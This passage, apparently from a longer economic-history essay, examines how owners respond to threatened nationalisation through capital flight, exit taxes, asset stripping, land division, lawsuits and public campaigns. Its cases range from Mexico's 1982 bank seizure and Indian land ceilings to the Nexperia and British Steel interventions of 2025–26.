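| Zedillo, with both changes | 22.7 | 20.0 | −1.4 |

Cumby and Levich used World Bank debt figures, which rose in some years only because the government had started counting more of its debts. Zedillo used the central bank's balance of payments data, which Buffie considers more accurate, but left out interest that Mexicans earned abroad and reinvested there. Correcting for misstated trade invoices lowers the totals because Mexican importers understated their purchases by more than exporters understated their sales. All six estimates show heavy capital flight in 1981 and 1982. For the year after the seizure, some show money leaving and others show it returning, so we can't tell from them whether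 the seizure worked.

Former officials told Maxfield, in interviews for *The International Political Economy of Bank Nationalization*, that on 5 August López Portillo saw evidence that one bank had sent $300 million abroad in a single day. They said he was also told that Bancomer, one of the two largest banks, had transferred $5 billion to American banks. The interviews were anonymous, and $5 billion would be more than half of any of the estimates of the outflow for all of 1982. But the president apparently believed the reports, and talks with his closest advisers convinced him that taking the banks and controlling foreign exchange would stop the outflow.

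The shareholders who lost their banks were not necessarily the depositors who had moved their dollars to Texas. Shareholders could not move a bank's branches, or its loans to Mexican companies, abroad.

### Evidence from many countries

Lensink and colleagues tested whether political risk is associated with capital flight in up to 89 developing countries, using averages for roughly 1970 to 1990. In their basic comparison, a country that scored one point worse on a seven-point scale of civil liberties had higher capital flight, measured by the residual method, by 0.65 percentage points of GDP a year. This was large relative to average flight of 1.57 per cent of GDP. Countries that had fought a foreign war had capital flight 1.9 percentage points of GDP higher.

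The study then ran more than 130,000 regressions, adding every possible combination of four economic variables from a list of 22, such as inflation and foreign debt. The average civil liberties effect fell to 0.48 points. None of the six political measures kept the same sign in every regression. A looser test required at least 95 per cent of the estimated distribution to lie on one side of zero. Three of the six measures passed it with the residual method, five with the Dooley method and none with hot money. The study supports a link between bad politics and capital flight, but it measures politics by wars, revolutions and missing freedoms, which owners may flee without fearing nationalisation.

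*Expropriations, Property Confiscations and New Offshore Entities* (Bayer, Hodler and colleagues, 2020) examines the threat of expropriation more directly. It combines news reports of confiscations with the Panama Papers, leaked records of more than 200,000 offshore companies, trusts and funds, and covers 160 countries month by month from 2007 to 2012. In a typical month, there was a 27 per cent chance that agents in a given country would set up at least one new offshore entity through the law firm whose records leaked. That chance rose by about three percentage points in the month when a run of confiscation reports began. Comparing months within the same country and year rules out slower changes, such as economic decline, as the explanation.

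Many of the confiscations, though, were from drug dealers and tax evaders. The effect was about five points in countries with effective governments and close to zero elsewhere. The authors take this as a sign that lawbreakers were hiding money from competent police. They suggest that owners under predatory rulers may already expect confiscation, or use agents in other countries. On his blog *The Price of Power*, Nikhil Kalyanpur describes a case closer to political expropriation, in which Ukrainian firms linked to the losing faction in a revolution were far more likely than others to restructure their ownership for legal protection.

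### Does flight restrain governments or provoke them?

Montesquieu thought that mobile wealth made rulers behave better. In France, capital flight changed policy but did not stop nationalisation. Blum nationalised arms factories in 1936 before he paused his reforms. Mitterrand's government devalued the franc three times between 1981 and March 1983, as the economics museum Citéco recounts, and then turned to austerity, but it kept the banks and industrial groups it had nationalised. In Chile, a financial panic after Allende's election in 1970 did not prevent the nationalisation of the copper mines. But these cases probably understate how much capital flight restrains governments, because they leave out any government that dropped a plan to nationalise for fear of it.

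Mexico is the best evidence that capital flight can provoke a seizure, and Peru is another example. President Alan García believed big business had agreed to accept lower profits and keep its money at home in return for policies that favoured local industry. By 1987 he thought the owners had broken the agreement by sending money abroad through the banks, and he moved to nationalise the banks. In both countries, capital flight strengthened the case for nationalisation, but officials also wanted to direct bank lending towards industry, and an unpopular president needed a popular gesture.

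After Mexico seized the banks, the shortage of foreign money began to help their owners. López Portillo refused to let his finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, resign, because the country needed him to renegotiate its debts. Silva Herzog used that position to strike several names from the list of new bank directors and assure foreign lenders that the banks would operate as before. By early 1990 the legislature had passed a bill to return the banks to private ownership. Maxfield concludes that the more a country needs foreign finance, the more power officials like Silva Herzog have over how it carries out a nationalisation. Moving money abroad may therefore do more to limit a seizure than to prevent it.

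### Closing the exits

Exchange controls usually require residents to get permission before buying foreign currency and exporters to sell their foreign earnings to the central bank. Under Mexico's controls, a dollar cost 50 pesos for priorities such as government debts and basic food imports, and 70 for less essential uses such as tourism. Mexico imposed the controls after more than a year of heavy capital flight, and they did not last long. The incoming president opposed them, and the International Monetary Fund made their removal a condition of its loans.

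France had more experience with controls than Mexico or Peru and, in Maxfield's view, ran them more successfully, but Brooks reports that border officers caught only a small part of what was leaving. The controls also could not make people want to hold francs. According to The Spectator (1982), by June 1982 the government had spent nearly half its reserves trying and failing to defend the franc. Controls probably slow flight and make it more expensive, especially for people without a banker willing to help, but they work best if they are in place before the panic.

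An exit tax usually taxes people who move abroad as if they had sold their shares on the day they left. West Germany adopted one in 1972, after the department store owner Helmut Horten moved to Switzerland and sold his company without paying German tax on the gain. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so rich Americans who want to escape its taxes have to give up their citizenship as well as move. Since 2008, those who give it up have owed tax on large unrealised gains.

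In the earlier model, an exit tax lowers m, the share of a holding's value that survives the move. Suppose a founder's shares cost 10 and are now worth 100. A 25 per cent tax on the gain takes 22.5, so m falls from 1 to 0.775. That is enough to keep a founder who expects to lose 10 per cent to a wealth tax by staying, but not one who expects to lose 40 per cent to expropriation. Revenue is a poor measure of how well an exit tax deters departures, because a tax that deterred everyone would raise nothing.

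Owners who see an exit tax coming can leave before it starts, so some governments backdate it. Germany's emergency decree of 8 December 1931 took a quarter of the assets of wealthy citizens who had given up their residence after 31 March that year. A proposed California tax on billionaires similarly based liability on residence on 1 January 2026, months before any vote. Backdating stops owners from avoiding the tax by moving at the last minute, but the government still has to collect from people who have moved away, which is much easier if they left property behind. The Nazis kept the German tax but changed its purpose, lowering the threshold in 1934 and using it to strip Jews of their property as they fled.

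## Running down, dividing or removing the threatened property

Owners who could not move their land or factories abroad often tried to leave less for the government to take. Exchange controls and exit taxes keep money in a country, but they do little to stop an owner from selling the cattle, cancelling repairs or transferring part of the farm to a relative.

### Four ways to leave less behind

| Action | What the owner saves | What the new holder loses |
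|---|---|---|
| Stopping investment | Money for repairs and new machines that the owner might never earn back | Output, until someone catches up on the neglected work |
| Removing equipment or livestock | Its resale value, or its use elsewhere | The items themselves, and part of the value of whatever needed them |
| Dividing the property among relatives or nominal owners | Sometimes all of it, if each piece falls below the legal limit | The property, though it stays in working order |
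| Selling before the law takes effect | The sale price, usually in cash | Buyers may pay more than the law would have charged, and people who cannot afford to buy get nothing |

Stopping investment and removing equipment are forms of asset stripping, which means selling, removing or running down the useful parts of a property before the government can take it. Asset stripping destroys value as well as moving it. Suppose a working farm is worth 100, and the owner sells the cattle and tractors for 15, leaving land and buildings worth 70. The new holder gets 30 less, but the owner gains only 15, so the other 15 is lost.

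Stripping therefore pays only if the owner is fairly sure of losing the farm. If the government would pay a fifth of the value, as in the earlier model, the chance of seizure has to be above 62.5 per cent for stripping to pay. At 50 per cent, the intact farm is worth 60 to the owner, and stripping it is worth 57, including the 15 from the sale. At 90 per cent, the intact farm is worth 28 and stripping it is worth 34.6.

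Owners stop investing much sooner. If a new drainage system costs 100 and adds 130 to the farm's value, the owner should cancel it once the chance of seizure passes 29 per cent. A government can therefore do a lot of damage to property by talking about expropriation for years, even if it never acts.

### Chile's farms, 1965–73

According to Food First's *Agrarian Reform and Counter-Reform in Chile*, 730 estates controlled half of the country's agricultural land in 1965. President Eduardo Frei sent Congress a land reform bill that November, but it did not become law until July 1967. It allowed the state to take farms larger than 80 hectares of good irrigated land, or the equivalent in poorer land. An owner of 240 good irrigated hectares could avoid the limit by dividing them equally among three children. While Congress debated the bill, many owners divided their estates among relatives or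 sold them in lots.

In 1966, before it had finished the main land reform law, Chile's Congress banned owners from dividing large farms without permission from the land reform agency. The main law, passed in 1967, also allowed the state to expropriate parcels that owners had split off from large estates since November 1964, the month Frei took office. This provision did not affect families that had divided their land earlier.

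Chile's land reform law let the state take land and buildings, but livestock and machinery still belonged to the owner. Most owners could also keep a "reserve" of up to 80 hectares, which often included the best fields and the main farm buildings. After Allende's election made faster expropriation likely, owners sent breeding cattle to slaughter, drove herds over the Andes into Argentina and moved machinery to their reserves. Much of this was legal. The cooperatives that took over the rest of the land had to get animals and tractors from a state that was running out of foreign currency.

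Farm output fell sharply in 1972 and 1973, but it is hard to say how much of the fall came from dismantling. Farm occupations, price controls, a truck owners' strike and problems in the new cooperatives also disrupted production.

Owners who let their farms decay took a risk, because the state could expropriate a badly worked farm of any size and pay less of the compensation in cash. In the model, neglect raised p and lowered c. Manufacturers faced a similar risk. A decree from 1932 let officials requisition factories that stopped supplying essential goods, so an owner who cut production could give the government legal grounds to take over the plant. Such provisions were valuable to Allende because he had no majority in Congress to pass new laws.

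### South Korea's early sales

South Korean landlords had about four years of warning. North Korea confiscated landlords' fields in March 1946. In 1948 the American military government in the South began selling former Japanese farmland to tenants, and South Korea's new constitution promised land to the farmers. The land reform law followed in 1949, and the government began carrying it out in 1950.

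By then landlords had privately sold roughly 700,000 chungbo (one chungbo is about a hectare), mostly to their tenants. This was around half the land that tenants had farmed in 1945. According to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*, the government distributed 577,000 chungbo, about 70 per cent of its target, to more than 1.6 million farmers. Private sales therefore probably transferred more land than the reform did.

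Landlords who sold early usually did better than those who waited. Under the law, landlords received one and a half times the land's annual harvest in bonds paid over five years, and inflation during the Korean War destroyed most of the bonds' value. A landlord who accepted the same price in cash in 1948 could buy a shop or a share in a factory. Tenants who bought privately had to pay sooner, and a landlord could pressure them by threatening to sell to someone else.

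But most of them ended up owning the land they farmed, which was the purpose of the reform. Early sales differ from the other three actions because an owner who sells to the intended beneficiaries carries out part of the reform. Landowners in Taiwan similarly began selling land and investing in other businesses after the rent cuts of 1949 reduced their profits and the price of land, according to Taiwan Today.

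### India's hidden land

Indian landowners had even longer to prepare, and they mostly kept their land. National planners were discussing ceilings on landholdings by 1953, but most states did not pass ceiling laws until around 1960. Many of the early laws set the ceiling per person rather than per family. With a limit of 30 acres a person, a couple with three children could divide 150 acres among themselves and have no surplus for the state to take.

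Landowners with more than that used *benami* transfers, putting the land in the name of someone with no real claim to it. The nominal owner might be a servant, a distant cousin or an invented person, and the landowner went on collecting the crop. The transfer cost little more than the registration fee, but the landowner had to trust the nominal owner, because a cousin with legal title could decide to keep the land.

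Tenants often lost the land they already farmed, as well as the chance of receiving surplus land. India's tenancy laws gave them secure tenure or a right to buy their fields, but usually let owners take back land for "personal cultivation". Landowners evicted tenants or persuaded them to sign "voluntary" surrenders, then hired some of them back as labourers. In Bombay State, the number of protected tenants fell from about 1.7 million in 1948 to 1.3 million in 1951. The tenants who lost their land would have been better off, at least in the short run, if the government had never announced a reform.

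In 1972 the central government issued stricter guidelines. The limit for the best irrigated land fell to between 10 and 18 acres for a family of five, so the family with 150 acres would now have to give up at least 132. The government also told states to disregard transfers made after January 1971, but many landowners had divided their property long before then, and others produced backdated documents. Since the first ceiling laws, states nationwide have declared about 7 million acres surplus, roughly 2 per cent of the cultivated area, and have distributed about 5 million.

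### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, makes simple chips that carmakers use in headlights, airbags and brakes. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. Wingtech was already on an American trade blacklist in September 2025, when the United States extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia could avoid the restrictions only if its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, left, according to *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (Corder and Chan, 2026).

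On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year. He could also block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

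The most serious allegations come from unnamed sources. Reuters' *Dutch government took control of Nexperia over fears it was being gutted* cites four people familiar with the government's thinking, who said Zhang had already sent chip designs and machine settings from Nexperia's Manchester plant to a Wingtech-owned plant in China. They said he planned to take equipment from Hamburg next, lay off 40 per cent of the European staff and close a research site in Munich. Bloomberg Law's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025), which also relied on unnamed sources, described a plan to transfer patents to China.

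The court case rests on narrower grounds. Members of Nexperia's management asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, to suspend Zhang. The judges were concerned, among other things, about Nexperia's very large orders for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. Wingtech argued that the orders secured capacity Nexperia lacked, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech, Nexperia Lock Horns in Amsterdam Court Over Control Fight* (2026). Its lawyers portrayed Zhang as a businessman steering the company through geopolitical trouble.

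The court suspended Zhang and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. In February 2026 it kept those measures in place and ordered an investigation, without yet deciding whether there had been mismanagement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says this is not expropriation, because the shares still belong to Wingtech's holding company. The holding company has, however, temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

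China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October 2025. Factories in China packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips, so carmakers soon ran short, and Honda had to halt some production. Beijing lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, which had been in force for 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described the suspension as a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill. The court's measures remained in force because they did not depend on his order.

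Nexperia has since split in practice. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese arm had largely rebuilt its own supply chain by September 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries. That is more than half its 2025 revenue of $2.04 billion. Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units, which it accuses of building a competing business. Wingtech rejects all the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

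On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech and its leaders to stop interfering in Nexperia's business. Wingtech says fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court also let the officials it had appointed look for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials have proposed leaving it with Nexperia's Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls "expropriation". Wingtech plans to appeal. The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

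The Dutch intervention may well have kept machines and patents in Europe. But it also set off the split in which Nexperia lost its Chinese operations, where the ministerial order could not be enforced.

### British Steel

The Chinese steelmaker Jingye paid about £53 million for British Steel in March 2020, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In March 2025 Jingye announced that it was considering closing the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain to make steel from iron ore, and said the plant was losing about £700,000 a day. Talks over a subsidy failed, and ministers said Jingye was refusing to buy enough coal and ore to keep the furnaces running.

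Jingye could have done irreversible damage without removing any machinery. If a blast furnace goes cold, the iron inside can solidify and make the furnace extremely expensive or impossible to restart. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed an emergency law that day. The law left Jingye as the company's owner but let ministers direct its managers, order raw materials and enter the site by force if necessary. Officials then secured the supplies, and the furnaces stayed alight.

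In July 2026 the UK government took ownership of British Steel, which it already controlled. *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026) reported that an independent valuer will decide how much Jingye receives, if anything. Jingye says that it rescued a collapsing company and invested in it for years, and that the government is offering "virtually zero", according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). It was still demanding payment on 25 August, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026).

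Jingye may have wanted to close the plant only because it lost money. Governments care less than owners do about whether an owner shuts a furnace for commercial reasons or out of spite, because the furnace is shut either way.

### Why suspicion brings a seizure forward

Suppose a government plans to take over a plant in a year, after passing a careful law. Seizing it today would cost an extra 20 per cent of the plant's original value in lawsuits and confusion. If the owner is removing 3 per cent of that value each month, waiting costs 36 per cent, so the government should act now. If the owner is removing 1 per cent a month, waiting costs only 12 per cent, so the government should wait. Ministers rarely know the rate, however, and can't easily tell whether a machine is leaving for repair or for good. They may therefore seize a plant early even if its owner has no plan to strip it.

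Owners have to consider whether stripping a property will make seizure more likely. In the farm example, when the chance of seizure is 70 per cent, stripping is slightly better than leaving the farm intact (45.8 against 44). But if the stripping alarms the government enough to raise the chance to 90 per cent, the value of stripping drops to 34.6. Stripping makes most sense for owners who can hide it, or who think the government has already decided whether to seize.

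The Bolsheviks rushed out their decree nationalising large industry in June 1918 partly because Russian owners were selling shares to Germans, whose government could demand compensation. Peru's military government occupied the big sugar estates almost as soon as it announced its land reform in 1969. At Nexperia and British Steel, the suspected loss of capacity prompted the intervention and came before any public plan to take the company.

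### Safeguards that worked

An early cut-off date is the simplest defence against division and sale. It works best when it falls before owners have time to act, as Chile's did for estates divided after Frei took office. India's date of January 1971 came more than a decade too late for many families. France had no effective rule of this kind in 1981, which helps to explain why it could find nothing illegal in the sale of Paribas's Swiss business. A cut-off date also needs reliable records, since owners can otherwise evade it by backdating deeds. It can also apply to honest transfers, such as a father giving land to a son who intends to farm it.

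Inventories help officials to prove that something has gone missing, but their accuracy depends on the people who compile them. West Bengal had more success than most Indian states because, from the late 1960s, peasant unions helped officials to find *benami* land, which was registered in someone else's name. The register might list a servant as a field's owner, but the neighbours knew who took the harvest. The state has only a few per cent of India's farmland but has accounted for about a fifth of all the ceiling land distributed in the country. Inventories are less useful for chip designs or AI model weights, because someone can copy these and leave the originals in place.

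Unlike a list of machines, an appointed administrator can stop an owner from neglecting property as well as removing it. Officials at Scunthorpe bought coal when the owner would not. At Nexperia, the court's administrator holds the votes that Wingtech could otherwise use to reinstate Zhang. But an administrator needs staff who will cooperate. Iran took over an oil refinery in 1951 but lost the foreign technicians who ran it, and Nexperia's managers in China stopped following instructions from Nijmegen.

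## Lawsuits, public campaigns and bargaining over compensation

Owners who cannot move their property or run it down can still sue, campaign in the newspapers or negotiate. Lawful resistance can delay a taking, raise the price, narrow the law or help defeat the government at an election before it acts.

A lawsuit that the owner expects to lose can still be worth its cost because it delays the taking. Suppose a government will take a business worth 100 and pay 20 for it. If a lawsuit holds up the taking for a year, the owner keeps that year's profit, say 10. Suppose also that an election falls within the year, and the government has a 40 per cent chance of losing to a party that would drop the plan. The owner then has the 10 in profit, a 40 per cent chance of keeping the 100 and a 60 per cent chance of receiving the 20, which together are worth 62. Of the gain of 42, 32 comes from the election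 and 10 from the extra year's profit.

### Indian landlords and the First Amendment

India's constitution, which came into force in January 1950, guaranteed equality before the law and required the government to compensate owners for property it took. At the same time, India's states were passing laws to abolish the zamindars, landlords who collected rent from cultivators and paid part of it to the government as land tax. The landlords challenged these laws in court almost at once.

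The landlords' best case was in Bihar, where the law paid small landlords 20 times their net yearly income but the largest only three times. A landlord with a net income of 200,000 rupees would receive 600,000 instead of the 4 million he would have received at the small landlords' rate. Kameshwar Singh, the Maharaja of Darbhanga and one of the largest landlords in India, argued that this sliding scale violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. The Patna High Court agreed in March 1951 and struck down the law. High courts upheld similar laws in Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh, so the Supreme Court might well have reversed the Bihar decision.

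Jawaharlal Nehru's government amended the constitution without waiting to find out. The First Amendment became law on 18 June 1951, just over three months after the Patna judgment. It stopped courts from using the constitution's fundamental rights to strike down laws that took over landed estates. It also created the Ninth Schedule, a list of 13 land laws that no court could overturn on those grounds. Later parliaments expanded the list to more than 280 laws.

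The landlords then challenged the amendment, and the Supreme Court upheld it that October. But in 1952 the court struck out two parts of the Bihar law that would have reduced their compensation. One dealt with the rent that tenants already owed them, and the other deducted the supposed cost of public works from the income used to calculate compensation. In Uttar Pradesh, the state did not take over the estates until July 1952, about a year and a half after the law passed. Landlords could use that time to evict tenants and transfer land to relatives.

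These gains were modest for a campaign that reached the country's highest court. The landlords' case rested on a constitutional right, but the party that wanted their land had enough votes to amend the constitution.

### India's bank case of 1970

Bank shareholders in India did better. On 19 July 1969 Indira Gandhi's government nationalised the country's 14 largest privately owned banks by emergency decree, which Parliament soon replaced with a law. Rustom Cooper, who held shares in several of the banks, sued. On 10 February 1970 the Supreme Court struck down the law by ten votes to one. The judges objected that it barred these banks from returning to banking while leaving their competitors alone, and that its method of calculating compensation left out assets such as goodwill, the value of a bank's reputation and customers.

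Four days later the government issued a new decree that took the same banks again. This time it fixed the payment at 874 million rupees (about $117 million) and let the banks choose cash in instalments, whereas the first law had relied on long-dated government bonds. The suit improved the terms, but the banks stayed in state hands. In the earlier model, it raised c and left p almost unchanged.

After Gandhi won a large majority in 1971, Parliament amended the constitution again. The state now had to pay only an "amount" for property, instead of "compensation", and courts could not ask whether it was adequate. Cooper's fellow shareholders kept their money, but the next group of owners could not use the same argument.

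### Mr Cube

British sugar refiners had no constitutional right to rely on, since Parliament could nationalise whatever it liked. When the Labour Party proposed to take over their industry in 1949, Tate & Lyle, the largest refiner, asked to send a deputation to the party's policy committee, but the committee refused to see it. On 15 September the stockholders passed a resolution empowering the directors to do everything they could to oppose the plan, according to *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1954), a House of Lords judgment on the company's taxes.

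A pressure group called Aims of Industry was already running the campaign, which starred Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump with arms and legs. The company could advertise very cheaply on its sugar cartons, of which it sold two million a day. Time's *Advertising* describes how it printed slogans such as "Tate, Not State" on them. Mr Cube also appeared on delivery trucks and on free holders for housewives' ration books, and shopkeepers handed out millions of leaflets. The historian David Kynaston, quoted in the blog post *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013), called the campaign "astonishingly effective" and thought the government had no answer to it.

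Tate & Lyle claimed £15,339 of campaign spending as a business expense in one year's tax assessment, though the whole campaign may have cost more. The tax inspector objected, and the case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which ruled for the company in 1954. HMRC's *BIM35570*, a page of the British tax authority's manual, explains that the majority treated the campaign as a defence of the company's title to its assets, much like a lawsuit over the ownership of a mine. At the standard income tax rate of 45 per cent, the deduction was worth about £6,900, so the government in effect paid for nearly half of the claimed spending on a campaign against it. The company's lawyer conceded that the spending would not have been deductible if Labour had announced a plan to buy the shares and leave the business intact, because a change of shareholders does not affect a company's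 trade.

Labour never nationalised sugar. In February 1950 it lost 78 seats and kept a majority of about six, too small for another fight over ownership. The Conservatives won the election of October 1951. According to the website Fulltable, Lord Lyle, the company's president, told stockholders in March 1951 that the company had "won the first round" with Mr Cube's help.

The Marxist scholar Ralph Miliband gave business propaganda, which included the sugar-lump campaign, much of the blame for Labour losing its majority, but *The fall of the Attlee Government, 1951* (Crowcroft and Theakston, 2013) finds that none of the usual explanations is convincing by itself. Voters were tired of rationing, and ministers were exhausted after a decade in office. New constituency boundaries gave the Conservatives an advantage of about 35 seats. One estimate cited in the paper suggests that Labour would have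 had a majority of about 60 on the old boundaries. Another suggests a majority of 40 or 50 if the prime minister, Clement Attlee, had waited until May, when petrol rationing ended.

Steelmakers also campaigned against nationalisation, but the law to nationalise their industry had passed before the election, and the government took over their companies in February 1951. Nationalising sugar was still only a manifesto promise. Timing probably helped Tate & Lyle at least as much as the Mr Cube campaign did.

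### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish employers fought a slower threat than the Sanders bill, which would transfer half of a company's ownership immediately. In the mid-1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits each year to funds that the unions would control. A company whose yearly profit was 10 per cent of its value would issue 2 per cent more shares a year, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years.

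*Socialists at the Gate* (Westerberg, 2020) draws on the archives of the Swedish Employers' Confederation, which make this the best documented of the campaigns. The employers considered bargaining and rejected it. In 1980 their representatives on a government commission proposed their own savings scheme, then withdrew it two months later. An internal memo warned that any counterproposal made the dispute look technical and gave the unions' idea some legitimacy.

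They turned to the public instead. In 1982, an election year, the confederation spent 26.5 million kronor on the issue, and Westerberg's figures suggest that all the business organisations together spent about 35 million. The confederation trained some 8,000 business owners to argue the case locally, because it believed employees trusted their own managers more than a national lobby. It sent separate material to hairdressers and taxi drivers because they talk to so many people.

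| Polls on the funds | September 1981 | August 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 38 per cent | 57 per cent |
| In favour | 27 per cent | 15 per cent |

The Social Democrats won the election in September 1982 anyway. An analysis for the Federation of Swedish Industries, which had helped pay for the campaign, concluded that the campaign had persuaded people about the funds but had failed to connect the funds with jobs and the economy, which voters cared about more. Voters ranked the funds only sixth among their concerns. Campaigns on a single measure, such as the one against California's Proposition 40 in 2026, do not face this problem, because people vote on that measure alone.

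On 4 October 1983, the day parliament opened, business owners marched through Stockholm against the proposed wage earners' funds. The organisers had told the police to expect 5,000 people. Adland's *The ad posters that mobilised 75,000 Swedes against wage earners' funds* puts the turnout at 75,000, while other sources put it at 100,000. The organising committee cost 12.5 million kronor that year, and the employers' confederation paid 78 per cent of it. A petition with 533,702 signatures followed. The confederation's lobbyist in parliament estimated that his side had written at least part of nearly half the opposition's speeches in the final debate. Parliament passed the law creating the funds on 21 December.

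By then the proposal had much less in it to oppose. A 1978 version exempted companies with 500 or fewer employees. A 1981 version dropped compulsory share issues, so the funds would have to buy shares at market prices with tax money. The final law set up five funds, limited each to 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, and ended payments into them after 1990. Kjell-Olof Feldt, the finance minister responsible for the law, had little faith in the funds, and during the debate a photographer caught him writing a rude poem about them.

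Business pressure probably helped to weaken the plan, but the most important concession, on compulsory share issues, came before the big campaign of 1982 and the march of 1983. The political scientist Erik Åsard, cited in Westerberg's *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, also credits the poor economy and the opposition parties for the milder version of 1978. The campaign lost the election and the vote in parliament. After the law passed, the employers discouraged business people from joining the funds' boards, which made it hard to recruit experienced managers. By 1991 the funds owned about 3.7 per cent of the stock market. A new centre-right government closed them down, which Westerberg attributes to ideology.

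### Peru's banks

On 28 July 1987, President Alan García announced that he would nationalise Peru's privately owned banks. He sent officials to take charge of them before Congress had voted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *33 Institutions Affected : Peru to Nationalize Banks Despite Opposition*, the law covered 10 banks and 23 finance and insurance companies and based compensation on the bank regulator's last audit.

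The bankers went to court, and within days judges ordered the officials out of the banks. On 8 August García agreed to wait for Congress. *The Political Evolution of the Industrial Bourgeoisie in Peru* (Sahley 1994) quotes an adviser at the finance ministry admitting that "we overlooked the legal aspect". Other judges later overturned two of the orders, and García signed the law on 9 October. By then the government had lost about ten weeks, which its opponents had used well.

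The country's largest private bank, Banco de Crédito, defended itself by selling just over half its shares to its own employees, so that García would have to take the bank from them. The employees paid $32 million, which they borrowed from a finance company in the same group with the shares as security. García declared the sale void, and on 15 October troops drove a tank through the bank's front doors. Francisco Pardo Mesones, the president of a smaller bank, had been sleeping in his office since 28 September and told The Christian Science Monitor that the government would have to carry him out.

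Most of the bankers otherwise avoided publicity and left the argument to CONFIEP, a young confederation of business associations, which bought full-page newspaper advertisements and presented the takeover as a threat to democracy. The novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, who did not own a bank, became the leading figure in the campaign against the takeover, and tens of thousands of people attended his rally in Lima on 21 August. Many poorer Peruvians, including part of the trade union movement, sided with the bankers, although García had expected them to welcome an attack on the rich. The government eventually dropped the policy.

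Of the three campaigns, this one is the most likely to have changed the outcome, because the government had passed its law and sent in soldiers but still could not carry the law out. But Sahley doubts that business advertising was the main reason. Almost 45 per cent of working people in Lima had informal jobs and received little from the state, and many Peruvians expected state-run banks to lend to members of the ruling party. CONFIEP organised this distrust well but had not created it. Mexicans, by contrast, had supported their president's seizure of the banks five years earlier.

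### Mexico's oil and the boycott

Foreign companies have no votes and seldom win public sympathy, so they have usually relied on economic pressure and bargaining over compensation. On 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated most of Mexico's foreign-owned oil industry after the companies defied a Supreme Court ruling on wages. The two largest owners were Royal Dutch Shell, through its British-run subsidiary Mexican Eagle, and Standard Oil of New Jersey.

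The companies refused to ship or buy Mexican oil and pressed manufacturers not to sell Mexico equipment. They also sued in foreign ports to seize cargoes of oil that they said still belonged to them. Exports fell sharply, and Mexico turned to Germany and Italy for customers. The boycott did not get the companies their oilfields back, but it gave the US government a reason to want a settlement, since few American officials wanted Mexico to depend on Nazi Germany for trade.

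A boycott works only while everyone keeps to it. Sinclair, one of the smaller American companies, made its own deal in 1940 for $8.5 million. In November 1941, weeks before the United States entered the war, the American and Mexican governments agreed to let one expert from each country value the remaining American properties. The experts settled on $24 million, plus about $5 million in interest. The British held out until 1947 and received much more, about $130 million including interest, partly because Mexican Eagle had owned the best new field.

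The American companies had put their losses at about $200 million. The disagreement over the amount was mostly about who owned the oil still underground, so the compensation depended largely on that question. The companies counted the oil as their property, while Mexico pointed out that its 1917 constitution gave the subsoil to the nation.

### Zambia's 51 per cent

Zambia got control of its copper mines with much less trouble. On 11 August 1969 President Kenneth Kaunda invited the foreign companies to sell 51 per cent of their shares to the state. The companies could not refuse, but the invitation was no surprise. Minor notes in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity* that at the Zambian Economics Club the previous December, several company officials had discussed a paper on a hypothetical takeover. They asked technical questions and did not object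 to the idea.

The two mining groups, Anglo American and Roan Selection Trust, bargained over terms instead. The government agreed to pay the book value of the shares, about $290 million in total, in bonds with 6 per cent interest over 8 and 12 years. The companies kept 49 per cent of the shares and received contracts to manage the mines and sell the copper. The government also replaced a royalty the companies had long disliked with a tax on profits. Owners who expect terms like these have little reason to risk a coup.

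The deal suited the companies partly because Zambia could not yet run the mines without them. Once the government became more confident, it changed the terms, much as Vernon's obsolescing bargain would predict. In 1973 Kaunda announced that Zambia would pay off the bonds early and end the management contracts. The companies had their money by then, but they lost the control that had made a minority stake attractive.

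### What American investors recovered

In *The Empire Trap* (2013), the economic historian Noel Maurer found that American investors almost always recovered the market value of property taken by foreign governments, or more, mainly because their own government intervened. It could cut off aid, block loans or restrict trade, and investors became skilled at drawing reluctant presidents into their disputes. *The Empire Struck Back*, Maurer's 2011 article on Mexico, concluded that the oil companies had manoeuvred Franklin Roosevelt into supporting them and had received more than full compensation.

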